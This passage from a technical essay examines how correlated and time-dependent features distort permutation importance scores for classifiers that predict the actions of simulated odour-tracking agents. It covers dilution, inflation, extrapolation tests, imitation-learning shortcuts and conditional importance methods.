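The high score of time since last odour fits the three modes of flight but does not independently confirm them, because the score and the modes come from the same kind of recordings. The score may arise from behaviour like that of Agent 3, which varies its forward speed substantially only when it is lost and then turns mostly clockwise. An agent that has gone a long time without odour is probably lost, so the classifier can use this feature to help predict both speed and turn. Any feature that identified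 the lost mode equally well would be similarly useful.

The concentration average covers about a third of a second and the encounter average almost two seconds, and the concentration average usually scores higher. Singh and colleagues also take this to support the idea that turning in flight requires decisions within a fraction of a second. The scores are weak evidence for this because the two averages measure different things as well as differing in length, and because the classes mix turns with speeds. A better test would compare short and long averages of the same signal in a classifier that predicts only turns.

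### The researchers' caveats

Singh and colleagues say they ran this analysis to measure how important the four variables are "to actual task performance". But the classifier predicts single actions, and none of the scores measures whether an agent reaches the source. A feature could help predict the agent's action at thousands of routine steps and have little effect on success, while another might matter only in the few moments when the agent is about to lose the plume.

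They do warn twice that the importance estimates are approximate, because the actions are binned and the features are correlated, but they do not estimate how large either effect is. For the method, they cite Breiman and also Strobl and colleagues, who proposed a conditional version of permutation importance for correlated features. But the procedure they describe is the ordinary shuffle, with no adjustment for the other features.

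They also note that variables other than these four may explain the agents' decisions better. In the dissertation, Singh adds that such variables could be highly correlated with the ones he studied, and that he knows of no theoretical tools for recovering the program a recurrent network carries out. Distance from the plume is one possible example. The agents stay close to the plume while tracking and stray much further in the other two modes, so this distance tends to grow with the time since the last odour. An agent might estimate the distance from its own movements and act on that estimate without keeping track of time. Time since last odour would still predict its actions well and could rank near the top.

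## How correlated features distort the scores

Singh and colleagues called their importance scores approximate partly because their features are correlated. Correlation can make a feature's score too high (inflation), because shuffling creates combinations of values that never occur in the recordings, and the classifier's predictions for them are little better than guesses. It can also make a score too low (dilution), because another column still holds much of the same information after the shuffle. Whether a score is too high or too low depends on what it is compared with, and researchers have used different standards, which explains some of their disagreements.

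A model extrapolates when it makes predictions for feature combinations absent from its training data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy. After a shuffle, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In the odour recordings, a shuffle could pair a strong odour reading with a long time since the last odour. Training corrects a model's errors only on combinations in the training data, so two models that agree on all the real data can make completely different predictions for combinations that don't occur in it.

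### Dilution: an exact copy

In the earlier worked example, an agent's action always equals its memory M, and a sensor S agrees with M 90% of the time. If S instead agrees with M every time, the recordings contain only two combinations of (M, S), each in half of the time steps: (0, 0) with action 0, and (1, 1) with action 1. A classifier is perfect on these recordings if it outputs 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Its outputs a and b for the impossible pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) can be anything.

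Shuffling M leaves half of the rows with the value they already had. In a quarter of all rows a 0 becomes a 1, which gives the pair (1, 0) with action 0, and the classifier is wrong there if a = 1. In another quarter a 1 becomes a 0, which gives (0, 1) with action 1, and the classifier is wrong there if b = 0. Shuffling S produces the same two pairs but with the opposite actions. The scores are therefore

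I_M = (a + 1 − b)/4

I_S = (1 − a + b)/4

They add up to 0.50 whatever a and b are. The correct output for (1, 0) is 0 after a shuffle of M and 1 after a shuffle of S, so either output loses accuracy in exactly one of the two tests. The same goes for (0, 1). Only four classifiers are possible:

| Classifier's rule | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Score of M | Score of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
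| Output M | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Output S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Output 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Output 1 if either is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All four classifiers predict every recorded action correctly. More recordings of the same agent would not help to choose between them, because the pairs on which they disagree never occur. Chance details of the training, such as which column a tree tested first, determine how the 0.50 is split between M and S. The scores accurately describe the classifiers, since the second one does use S. They mislead only as evidence about the agent, because its policy uses M throughout, yet M scores 0 with the second classifier.

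Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a requirement that rules out this kind of result. As two features become redundant, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, the explanation should approach the one obtained after merging them. Merging M and S would produce a column that scores 0.50, but M scores only half that for the last two classifiers in the table.

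With a third copy, T, even the total is no longer fixed. One possible classifier outputs whichever value most of the three columns hold. Shuffling any one column never changes its output, so all three features score 0 even though the classifier predicts every action correctly. A forest of three trees that each read a different copy would vote this way. Another classifier outputs 1 when an odd number of the columns are 1. It is also perfect on the recordings, but changing the value in any one column reverses its output, so each copy scores 0.50 and the same information is counted three times.

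Correlated features can all get low permutation scores, and random forests are prone to this because their trees vote. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a random forest classifies about 97% of test cases correctly in a breast-cancer data set, yet the permutation scores make every feature look unimportant. Many of the features are correlated, so the forest can do without any one of them.

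### Dilution: partial copies

Features need not be exact copies for dilution to occur. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out how much a score falls when the features are normally distributed and the best prediction is a weighted sum of them. Suppose p features have variance 1, the same correlation c with one another and the same covariance τ with the outcome. (Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations.) With squared error as the loss, each feature scores

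2(τ / (1 − c + pc))²

With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.9, a feature scores 0.98 on its own, 0.27 as one of a correlated pair, and 0.012 as one of ten correlated features. An independent feature with a covariance of only 0.6 scores 0.72, so it outranks both members of the pair even though either of them predicts the outcome better by itself.

A negative correlation has the reverse effect. At τ = 0.4, two features score 0.32 each when they are uncorrelated and 1.28 each when c = −0.5. When one is high the other tends to be low, so their effects partly cancel, and the model needs large coefficients on both to predict the outcome. Shuffling either one then greatly increases the prediction error.

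Gregorutti and colleagues could not derive an equally simple formula for classifiers, whose error changes only when a shuffle changes the predicted class. For an action classifier, their earlier formula is a guide to the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Inflation in a simulation

To measure inflation, Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which they knew how much each feature mattered. Each of ten features was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the outcome was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the other five had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features were independent in one version, while x_1 and x_2 had a correlation of 0.9 in the other. Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 observations, fitted a random forest, a neural network and a linear model, and ranked the features by permutation importance,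 averaging the ranks over 50 runs.

When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them as their coefficients imply. When x_1 and x_2 were correlated, the forests and neural networks ranked them above x_3, x_4 and x_5, which had the same coefficient as x_1 and x_2, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models kept the correct order.

In the linear models, a feature's expected score, 2β_j²Var(x_j) as given earlier, depends only on that feature's coefficient and variance, so correlation with other features doesn't change it as long as the coefficients stay the same. In this simulation, the expected score is about β_j²/6, which is 0.17 for a coefficient of 1 and 0.24 for a coefficient of 1.2.

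Gregorutti and colleagues' formula follows from the same result, even though their scores fall as correlation rises. Hooker and Mentch kept the coefficients at 1 when they introduced the correlation. Gregorutti and colleagues instead kept each feature's covariance with the outcome fixed, which forces the coefficients down, to τ/(1 + c) for a pair. Whether correlation lowers a linear model's scores therefore depends on whether the coefficients or the covariances stay fixed.

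A linear model's scores are also only as reliable as its coefficients. Hooker and Mentch had plenty of data and very little noise, so their fits recovered the coefficients well. If x_2 were an exact copy of x_1, coefficients of 3 and −2 would fit the data as well as 1 and 0, since 3x − 2x = x. The scores grow with the square of the coefficient, so x_1 would score nine times as high as it did with a coefficient of 1, and x_2 would score four times as high as that same baseline instead of zero.

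### Why forests inflate the scores

Hooker and Mentch traced the problem in forests to the leaves, the groups of training examples at the ends of a tree's branches. A regression tree predicts the average outcome of the examples in the leaf where a new point lands. With two features, each leaf covers a rectangle of feature values. Every rectangle must contain some training examples, even if it covers a region with almost no data.

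They showed this with a simpler simulation in which the outcome was x_1 plus noise, and x_2 had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with x_1. The 200 training points lay in a band along the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled points filled the whole square. Suppose that shuffling x_2 moves a point from near (0.1, 0.1), where the outcome is about 0.1, to (0.1, 0.9). The correct prediction is still 0.1, but no training points are nearby, so the leaf that covers this corner has to extend to the band. In some trees it extends down to points near (0.1, 0.1), and the prediction stays about right. In others it extends across to points near (0.9, 0.9), and the tree predicts about 0.9. If half the trees did each, the forest would predict 0.5. This error raises the score of x_2, even though x_2 has no effect on the outcome.

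On real data, the trees that use x_2 barely reduce the forest's accuracy, because a high x_2 nearly always comes with a high x_1. Using x_2 instead of x_1 matters only after shuffling, which creates points where the forest would never have to make a prediction in practice.

This explains the score of a useless feature, but in the ten-feature simulation both x_1 and x_2 had real effects, and both scores rose. Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated features with effects in the same direction form a stronger joint signal. Moving along the diagonal changes both features at once, which changes the outcome twice as much as changing one alone. The trees therefore split on the pair more often, and their predictions follow it more closely than they follow the independent features.

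More data can reduce the distortion. In a further test, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x_1 and x_2 to 0.8 and varied both the correlation and the number of observations, from 100 to 5,000. In small data sets, even mild correlation ranked the pair above features with a coefficient of 1. With more observations, this no longer happened at weak correlations, presumably because the once-empty regions filled up. At strong correlations, the pair's rank also fell as the data grew, but more data cannot fill a region where observations almost never occur.

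### Other models, other errors

Neural networks have no leaves, and their errors are less systematic than those of decision trees. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on similar correlated data, the networks disagreed much more outside the band of training data than inside it. A network's output can vary widely where there is no training data, which raises the score of whichever feature the analyst shuffled.

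This does not happen with every network. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation with 50 new data sets. At a correlation of 0.9, the pair's scores rose in the forests, but in the networks they stayed close to their values for independent features. The networks explained about 99% of the variance in new data, compared with 85% for the forests. The networks may have approximated the true weighted sum closely enough to be accurate even where there was no data.

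Borgonovo and colleagues also found the opposite pattern, in a data set of Boston house prices. Extrapolation distorted the forest's scores much less than those of a linear regression that included products of pairs of features as well as the features themselves. ZN, the feature the regression ranked highest, scored about 220 in units of squared error, although predicting the average price for every house would give a squared error of only about 84. When they replaced the free shuffle with one that kept the values realistic, ZN's score fell to 0.72. The regression is more vulnerable because a shuffle can make a product of two features very large, while the forest's predictions are averages of training outcomes and so stay within the range of real prices.

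A restricted shuffle, however, can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated features, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025).

### How a useless feature gets into the trees

A feature that the forest never tests always scores 0, however strongly it is correlated with the others, so correlation can inflate a feature's score only if the trees test that feature. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) explains how correlated features get into the trees and describes two separate mechanisms behind their high scores.

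One simulation generated an outcome from twelve features, each with variance 1. The first four had a correlation of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and five zeros. The fourth feature, x_4, had no effect of its own, so one might expect a good measure of importance to rank it far below x_5, whose coefficient was −5.

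The first mechanism is how a tree grows. The training algorithm picks each split by looking at one feature at a time, and at the first split it ignores the others. When x_4 rises by 1, the three features correlated with it each rise by 0.9 on average, so the outcome rises by 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8. When x_5 rises by 1, the outcome falls by only 5, so x_4 looks like the better predictor at the first split. Nicodemus and colleagues repeated the simulation with 500 data sets of 2,000 observations and found that the outcome had a correlation of 0.79 with x_4 and −0.36 with x_5.

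How often the trees split on x_4 depends on a setting usually called mtry, the number of randomly selected features available at each split. With mtry set to 1, x_4 is the only candidate whenever it is selected, but with mtry set to 8, x_1 or x_2 is usually available too and tends to be chosen instead. In both studies, the scores of correlated features with small or zero coefficients were most exaggerated at low settings. Changing mtry can change the ranking of an agent's features, even if it barely affects the forest's accuracy.

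The second mechanism is the shuffle, which breaks the feature's links with both the outcome and the other features. Strobl and colleagues put this in terms of hypothesis tests. An ordinary permutation score should average zero if the feature is independent of both the outcome and all the other features, so a positive score could mean that either condition fails. Analysts usually care only about dependence on the outcome. Dependence on the other features matters only in combination with the first mechanism, since breaking the link between x_4 and x_1 does no damage unless some trees have used x_4 as a stand-in.

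Correlation alone adds almost nothing to a feature's importance score. When Nicodemus and colleagues set all twelve coefficients to zero, the correlated features scored only about 0.014 higher than the others. They also found that trees favored correlated features only at the first split. Over all the splits in a forest, the strong independent features x_5 and x_6 appeared slightly more often, because x_2 adds little once a tree has split on x_1. Strobl and colleagues had found that some preference for correlated features remained over all splits, and Nicodemus and colleagues attribute the difference to the settings that control how deep the trees grow.

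### Is it a bias?

Strobl and colleagues treat the high score of x_4 as an error because its coefficient is zero. Nicodemus and colleagues argue that it is not necessarily an error, because a forest is not a linear regression and nobody should expect its scores to reproduce regression coefficients. They place the scores somewhere between the results of a regression on each feature alone and the results of a regression on all the features together.

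Whether this is a fault depends on the question. In a genetic study, markers that lie close together on a chromosome are often correlated. If one of them affects a disease, high scores for its neighbours help researchers find the right region. In a smaller study meant to identify the marker responsible, the same high scores are false leads. Reyero Lobo and colleagues similarly note that someone looking for new information may want a redundant feature to score lower, while someone interested only in predictive usefulness may not. An analyst who asks what a policy uses has an aim like that of the second genetic study, so the score of S in the exact-copy example is also a false lead.

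Even for one clearly stated question, the ordinary score mixes several quantities. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, derived what a forest's permutation score approaches as the data set grows, using squared error. With scikit-learn's version of the score, the limit is a sum of three terms:

1. the explained variance that would be lost without the feature,
2. the variance in the prediction that the feature would cause if it varied independently of the others, and
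3. a term for how far the shuffle shifts the average prediction at given values of the other features, which is zero when the features are independent.

For example, a linear model might have two normally distributed features with variance 1, coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. For either feature, the first term is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, the second is 1 and the third is 0.9² = 0.81. They add up to 2, as the linear formula predicts. Without correlation, the terms would be 1, 1 and 0, which also add up to 2. The score is the same, but the loss from removing the feature is about a fifth as large when the features are correlated. So even in a linear model, the score overstates how much unique information a feature carries.

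Bénard and colleagues assume that every combination of feature values can occur, so that with enough data the forest learns the right prediction everywhere. If some combinations never occur, extrapolation adds a further error that more data will not remove.

### A test for extrapolation

The analyst can check whether a forest is extrapolating. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test whose name stands for Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation. It works as follows:

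1. Add a column of random numbers to the data before training the forest. This baseline feature is independent of all the others.
2. Shuffle one real feature in the test data and pass each altered row through the forest. In every tree, find the training examples in the leaf where the row lands, and compute the row's average distance from them.
3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline feature.
4. Compare the two distances for each row and average the differences. Then swap the two distances at random within rows, many times over, to see how often chance alone produces an average difference as extreme as the real one. That share is the p-value.

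The comparison works because shuffling a dependent feature produces unrealistic rows, which lie further from the training examples than ordinary rows do. Shuffling an independent feature keeps the rows realistic, so this distance doesn't grow.

In a simulation with 500 observations and eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the test gave the correlated pair p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002. For the other six features, the median p-value was well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which a table of correlations would not show because their correlation is zero. In another simulation, six of the eight features formed two correlated blocks of three. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, while conditional permutation importance ranked them first. The test gave low p-values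 for the six correlated features, whose scores were inflated.

The test gives less clear results when the dependence is weaker. At a correlation of 0.25, the middle half of the p-values ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.7 or above. The scores were only slightly inflated at that level, and Foote and Krizanc advise against a strict threshold of 0.05. The test also fails when there are many features, because all distances become similar in high dimensions. This is less of a problem for an action classifier with seven inputs than for data on thousands of genes.

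A low p-value shows that the forest had to extrapolate, but not whether it extrapolated badly. For example, a classifier that reads only M gives S a score of exactly 0. If S were a copy of M, the test would still flag S, because the shuffled rows would be just as unrealistic. With tens of thousands of time steps, even a trivial dependence between features could produce a tiny p-value, especially because neighbouring steps are not independent. The analyst should also look at the size of the extra distance, and could swap the labels for whole episodes at a time to account for the dependence between steps.

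### Which error to expect

Dilution should dominate when several features are near-copies of each other and the classifier spreads its reliance over all of them, as forests with a low mtry do by design. Scoring by accuracy strengthens the effect, because a shuffle that changes some trees' votes but not the forest's prediction doesn't lower the score.

Scores should mostly be inflated when two features are strongly correlated but each adds information, so that the classifier relies on both and cannot use one to correct for a wrong value in the other. The inflation is worse with little data, flexible models and products of features. It is also worse when importance is measured with a loss that has no upper limit, such as squared error or log loss, whereas a fall in accuracy cannot exceed the classifier's original accuracy.

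Both errors can occur together, when two correlated features split credit between them but the pair as a whole ranks too high against the other features. A rough check is to shuffle the correlated features as a group and compare the group's score with the sum of their separate scores. For the three exact copies, the group scores 0.50, while the separate scores add up to 0 with the majority rule and 1.50 with the odd-number rule. A sum far below the group's score points to dilution, and one far above it may point to inflation, although the two coin flips described earlier produce the same pattern without any correlation.

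Dilution probably explains the low score of the current odour reading in Singh and colleagues' classifiers. The three columns calculated from past odour readings partly overlap, so their scores could be too high or too low.

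## Why features recorded from an agent depend on one another

In the odour study, fixed rules link the current odour reading and the three features calculated from it, and shuffling one of these four columns breaks the rules in a large share of the rows. The other features also depend on one another, for reasons that apply to almost any recording of an agent.

### Columns calculated from one signal

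The agents detect odour only at concentrations of at least 0.0001, on a scale that ends at 1. Time since last odour is zero exactly when the current reading reaches that threshold, so this column alone shows whether the agent smells anything now. (The study defines the feature only in words. If the count starts at the first step of a whiff, zero still implies odour, but odour no longer implies zero.)

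The current reading enters the average concentration with weight α, so the average is never less than α times that reading. Each step without odour multiplies the average by 1 − α, and no reading exceeds 1, so after k such steps in a row the average is at most (1 − α)^k. With α = 0.2, as in the earlier example, this limit is 0.33 after five steps and 0.004 after one second.

The table shows two moments from an invented recording. In the first, the agent is in the plume, and in the second, it has gone 40 steps without odour. The last two rows show the same moments after a shuffle has swapped their values of "time since last odour".

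| Record | Odour reading | Time since last odour | Average concentration | Average encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the plume | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 40 steps later | 0 | 40 | 0.00004 | 0.02 |
| In the plume, shuffled | 0.5 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 40 steps later, shuffled | 0 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.02 |

Neither shuffled row could occur. In the third row, the agent smells odour although 40 steps have passed since it last smelled any, and the average is over 2,000 times its upper limit of 0.00013. In the fourth row, the agent smells nothing although odour is present according to the time column.

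For all five agents, 40 steps without odour is long enough to count as lost. A tree that first tests the time since last odour will therefore classify the third row as lost flight, while one that first tests the odour reading will classify it as tracking. The forest's prediction depends on how many trees of each kind it happens to contain.

Such rows are common. If the agent detects odour in a share p of the time steps, shuffling either the odour reading or the time column makes a share 2p(1 − p) of the rows impossible by the zero rule alone, or 42% at p = 0.3. The limits on average concentration make more rows impossible.

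### Sensed wind and the agent's own movement

A flying insect feels apparent wind, the sum of the ambient wind and the wind created by its own motion, as van Breugel, Jewell and Houle (2022) explain in *Active anemosensing hypothesis*. The simulated agents' sensor probably works in a similar way. Its range suggests this, and Singh and colleagues call the input "relative wind-velocity" in the preprint.

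Suppose that the agent moves over the ground at speed v in the direction it is facing, at an angle θ to the direction in which the wind blows. With a wind of 0.5 metres per second, the readings would be

w_x = 0.5 cos θ − v

w_y = −0.5 sin θ

At the top speed of 2.5 metres per second, w_x lies between −3.0 and −2.0, and when the agent barely moves, it lies between about −0.5 and 0.5. Since the agents mostly fly at one of these two speeds, one could tell from w_x which speed the agent chose one step earlier, regardless of the wind. As long as the wind keeps its direction, w_y, a sensory feature, would also be an exact function of head direction, an internal one. The simulator may differ in detail, because the wind also pushes the agent along.

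If actions persist, a feature that carries a trace of the last action helps to predict the next one. Suppose an agent flies fast half the time and repeats its previous speed in 95% of steps. A classifier that predicts only the speed, by checking whether w_x is below −1.25, is right 95% of the time. Shuffling w_x lowers its accuracy to 50%, so the importance score of w_x is 0.45. The score would be the same if the policy did not use the wind sensor and set the speed from memory, since a hidden state that changes slowly tends to produce the same action several times in a row.

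This could explain part of the high score of w_x in the odour study, but that is an inference from the published setup. Singh and colleagues do not report how often their agents repeat an action or how much of the score comes from self-motion.

### The same shortcut in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a model learns to predict the expert's action from the observations, as an action classifier does with an agent's recordings. Unlike the classifier, the clone then has to act by itself, which can expose a shortcut that went unnoticed in held-out data.

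*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that receives images of the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, so it predicts the driver's actions well but drives badly. If an analyst shuffled the light's values, the light would get a high importance score. That score would be correct for the clone but not for the driver, who doesn't use the light to decide when to brake.

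To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in several control tasks and Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. All the clones had near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the clone that received the previous action predicted held-out actions better but earned lower rewards.

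The same pattern appeared in an earlier driving study that used a realistic video game. Giving the clone the car's past positions improved its predictions of held-out actions (perplexity 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance that the clone without past positions did and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely.

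Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call a common version of this the "copycat problem" in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the clone can easily recover past actions from its observations. For example, a driver waits at a red light and then sets off. A clone that always repeats the previous action matches the driver at every step except the one where the light turns green, but it would never set off if it drove the car itself.

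Wen and colleagues tested for copying by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six simulated robot tasks. The error in predicting the clones' actions was about a third of the error for the expert's with a running robot, and less than a thirtieth with a humanoid one. Clones whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn lower rewards. Leaving past actions out of the input does not prevent copying, because clones commonly learn to recover those actions from the sequence of observations, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021).

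Researchers disagree about the cause. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that the main problem is feedback, because the clone's actions change what it observes next and its inputs drift away from the training data. *MOON* (2026) studied navigation policies that fail to change course after a mistake. Most of the harm remained when the researchers replaced the visual history with copies of the current image or with noise, so copying past behaviour cannot be the whole explanation. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) also found that history can improve the fit while worsening performance, but did not determine whether the cause is copying or the greater number of unfamiliar inputs that come with a longer history.

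Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* that older regression-based clones depended too much on past actions, while diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, depended on them too little. A random forest might therefore use the trace of the last action heavily or hardly at all, and an analyst has to check which.

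### The policy shapes the recording

The policy also determines which situations appear in the recording, and therefore which features are correlated. In *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to understand Odor Plume Tracking*, walking agents that lost the plume paused and searched nearby, while flying agents made broad, sweeping turns. A long time since the last odour would probably correlate with slow movement in recordings of the walkers and with wide turns in recordings of the flyers.

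The environment can also make features depend on one another. In constant wind, the plume's centreline runs in the direction of the wind, so an agent that follows one also follows the other, and recordings can't show which one it is tracking. When Singh and colleagues turned the wind 45° during the episode, the agents flew on average along the centreline, at about 45° to the wind.

The rules for ending and selecting episodes also change the correlations between features. An episode ends when the agent strays more than 2 metres from the plume, so the recordings contain no long flights far from it. If the analyst keeps only successful episodes, there are few examples of how the other features vary when the agent has gone a long time without detecting odour.

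Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *BPP* that a relationship learned from one policy's behaviour can fail badly under another's. They trained simulated robots on expert demonstrations of entering a password, then tested whether a classifier could tell how many buttons had been pressed from a robot's internal features. The classifier could do this on new expert recordings, but when the robots acted for themselves, its error rose 2.9-fold or 7.2-fold, depending on how many future actions the robots had learned to predict at once.

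Training the network explicitly to represent the number of presses improved its accuracy on expert recordings, but on the robots' own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations covered too few of the possible histories. The features that indicated the count in the expert's histories did not indicate it in the robots' own.

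Good control can even hide a variable that the policy depends on. Suppose the heating controller described earlier had a heater strong enough to keep the room within a few tenths of a degree of 19°C. If the log recorded temperature in whole degrees, every row would show 19. Shuffling the column would change nothing, so temperature would score 0 even though it is the controller's only input.

### Neighbouring time steps

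At 25 steps per second, each row of the odour recordings nearly repeats the one before. The "time since last odour" feature either rises by one or is zero, and the "average encounters" feature keeps 96% of its previous value at each step. If new encounters arrived at random, the 300 steps of a full episode would give about as much information about the mean of "average encounters" as six independent values (300 × (1 − 0.96)/(1 + 0.96) ≈ 6).

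The analyst should therefore hold out whole episodes. With a random 80–20 split of single steps, 96% of test steps would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A deep tree could use the nearly identical head directions and averages to match a test step to its neighbour, then repeat the neighbour's action. This would raise the test accuracy and exaggerate the importance of slowly changing features.

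Singh and colleagues split by episode, but their episodes are not fully independent either. The 240 starting conditions combine 15 locations, eight head directions and two starting times one second apart, in plumes that they computed in advance. Two episodes that differ only in starting time therefore encounter almost the same sequence of wind and puffs, and a random split can put one in each set. Holding out whole starting locations would be stricter.

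An ordinary shuffle also destroys a column's order in time. This matters only if the classifier takes earlier rows as well as the current one. The shuffled data could then contain a head turn of 170° in one step, although the agents can turn at most 45°.

Shuffling blocks of consecutive steps keeps the order within each block, and swapping the column between whole episodes keeps the order within each episode. Both can still produce impossible records, because the column comes from a different stretch of flight than the rest of the row. For a classifier that takes one row at a time, block shuffling hardly changes the average score, but it can make the score vary much more from one shuffle to the next. In the earlier example with the memory M, a single shuffle of 1,000 rows gave a score of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.016. If M kept its value for 50 steps at a time, there would be only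 20 blocks to shuffle, and the standard deviation would be 0.115.

Swapping values between episodes at matching steps also preserves whatever the episodes have in common. In the switch-once condition, for example, the wind always turns one or two seconds after the start. A feature that predicts actions only because it tracks elapsed time would still predict them after such a swap, so it would get a low score.

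Another option is to shift the column within its own episode, moving values that run off the end to the beginning. This keeps nearly all of the column's order, but the result can depend on the size of the shift. In four of the five agents, the hidden state repeats every 17 to 28 steps while the agent is lost. If the flight path repeats at the same rate, shifting head direction by one full cycle would line it up with the actions again.

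### Checks an analyst can run

The simplest check is to list the rules the features must satisfy and count how many shuffled rows break them. For the odour features, these are the zero rule and the two limits on average concentration. To find dependence that no known rule describes, the analyst can train a model to predict each feature from the others and test it on held-out episodes. Separate models for each agent and wind condition are better, because pooling the data can hide a relationship that holds in only one of them.

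To find out how much the classifier gains from persistence, she can measure how often the agent repeats its previous action. If agent 1 did so in 80% of steps, the forest's accuracy of 84% would be only 4 points higher than that of always predicting a repeat, although it is 51 points above the majority-class baseline. She can also score the classifier on only the steps where the action changes, since predicting a repeat is always wrong there.

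The next step is to add the previous action as a feature and retrain the classifier. If the score of w_x then falls sharply, much of its original score probably came from the trace of the last movement. If the score barely changes, the classifier still relies on w_x for something else. As in the cattle study, a high score for the previous action would not show that it causes the next one, because the hidden state may have produced both.

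A more direct test is to split the wind reading into ambient wind and self-motion and give the classifier both. As van Breugel and colleagues point out, this takes only a vector subtraction when the agent's trajectory is known, as it is in a simulation. But the agent receives only the combined reading, so neither component is a sensory feature.

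## What the corrected measures estimate

The two main ways to avoid scoring a classifier on impossible rows are to replace a feature's values with others that fit the rest of the row and to train a new classifier without the feature. Both also change the score so that it measures only the information a feature adds to the other columns. This matters for the earlier agent, whose action always equals its memory M and whose sensor S agrees with M 90% of the time. For the classifier that outputs M, the ordinary scores were 0.50 for M and 0 for S.

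### Redrawing the feature

Conditional permutation importance replaces feature j with a value X̃_j drawn from its distribution given the other features:

C_j = E[L(Y, f(X̃_j, X_{−j}))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

The analyst makes the draw without looking at the action. In the example, she shuffles M separately within the 500 rows with S = 0 and the 500 rows with S = 1. The first group has 450 rows with M = 0 and 50 with M = 1, so the probability that a row keeps its value of M is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability is the same in the second group. Accuracy therefore falls from 1.0 to 0.82, which gives M a score of 0.18. The score for S is still 0.

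The result depends on the classifier. One that outputs S instead is right 90% of the time. If the analyst redraws S given M, the new value still equals M with probability 0.9, so the accuracy stays the same and S scores 0, even though the classifier uses only S. M also scores 0, because the classifier ignores it. An ordinary shuffle would give S a score of 0.40. The conditional score measures how much accuracy a classifier gains from the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict, and here that part of S is noise.

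With real data, the analyst has to estimate the distribution she draws from. For random forests, Strobl and colleagues take it from the trees:

1. Choose the features to condition on, for example those whose correlation with feature j is at least 0.2.
2. In each tree, collect the cutpoints at which the tree splits those features. Extend each cutpoint across the whole data set, so that together they form a grid.
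3. Shuffle feature j within each cell of the grid, using the examples that the tree did not train on, and record the fall in accuracy.
4. Average the falls over all the trees.

In the twelve-feature simulation, the correlated features x_1 and x_2 now scored about the same as the independent features with equally large coefficients. The useless but correlated x_4 still scored higher than the useless independent features, though by much less than before.

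The grid contains only features that the tree splits on. A tree that splits only on M has no cutpoint for S, so the whole data set is one cell and the shuffle is ordinary. This procedure would therefore give M a score of 0.50, not the 0.18 that the formula implies.

Very small cells cause the opposite problem. Strobl and colleagues wrote that conditioning too strictly does no harm in theory, but Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, warn that it limits the effect of the shuffle. If a cell holds a single row, its value cannot change. Debeer and Strobl condition on another feature only if 1 − p exceeds a threshold s, where p is the p-value of a test for association with feature j. Raising s moves the score towards ordinary permutation importance. An agent's many time steps would make almost any dependence significant, as with the test for extrapolation,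 so the threshold might exclude very few features.

A method from Fisher and colleagues works with any model. The analyst trains a second model to predict feature j from the other features, shuffles its prediction errors across rows and adds them back to the predictions. This assumes that the errors have the same distribution whatever values the other features take. The method can produce values outside the feature's range, so Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each feature to a normal scale by rank and convert it back afterwards. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the features are jointly normal on that scale.

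The odour features do not fit this assumption well, because the time since last odour is exactly zero whenever the agent smells anything. The choice of method can also change a score greatly. This procedure reduced the score of the Boston housing feature ZN to 0.72, while another restricted method from the same paper gave 54.

### Refitting without the feature

Drop-and-refit importance, also called leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, compares the original classifier with a new one, f_{−j}, trained without feature j:

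D_j = E[L(Y, f_{−j}(X_{−j}))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

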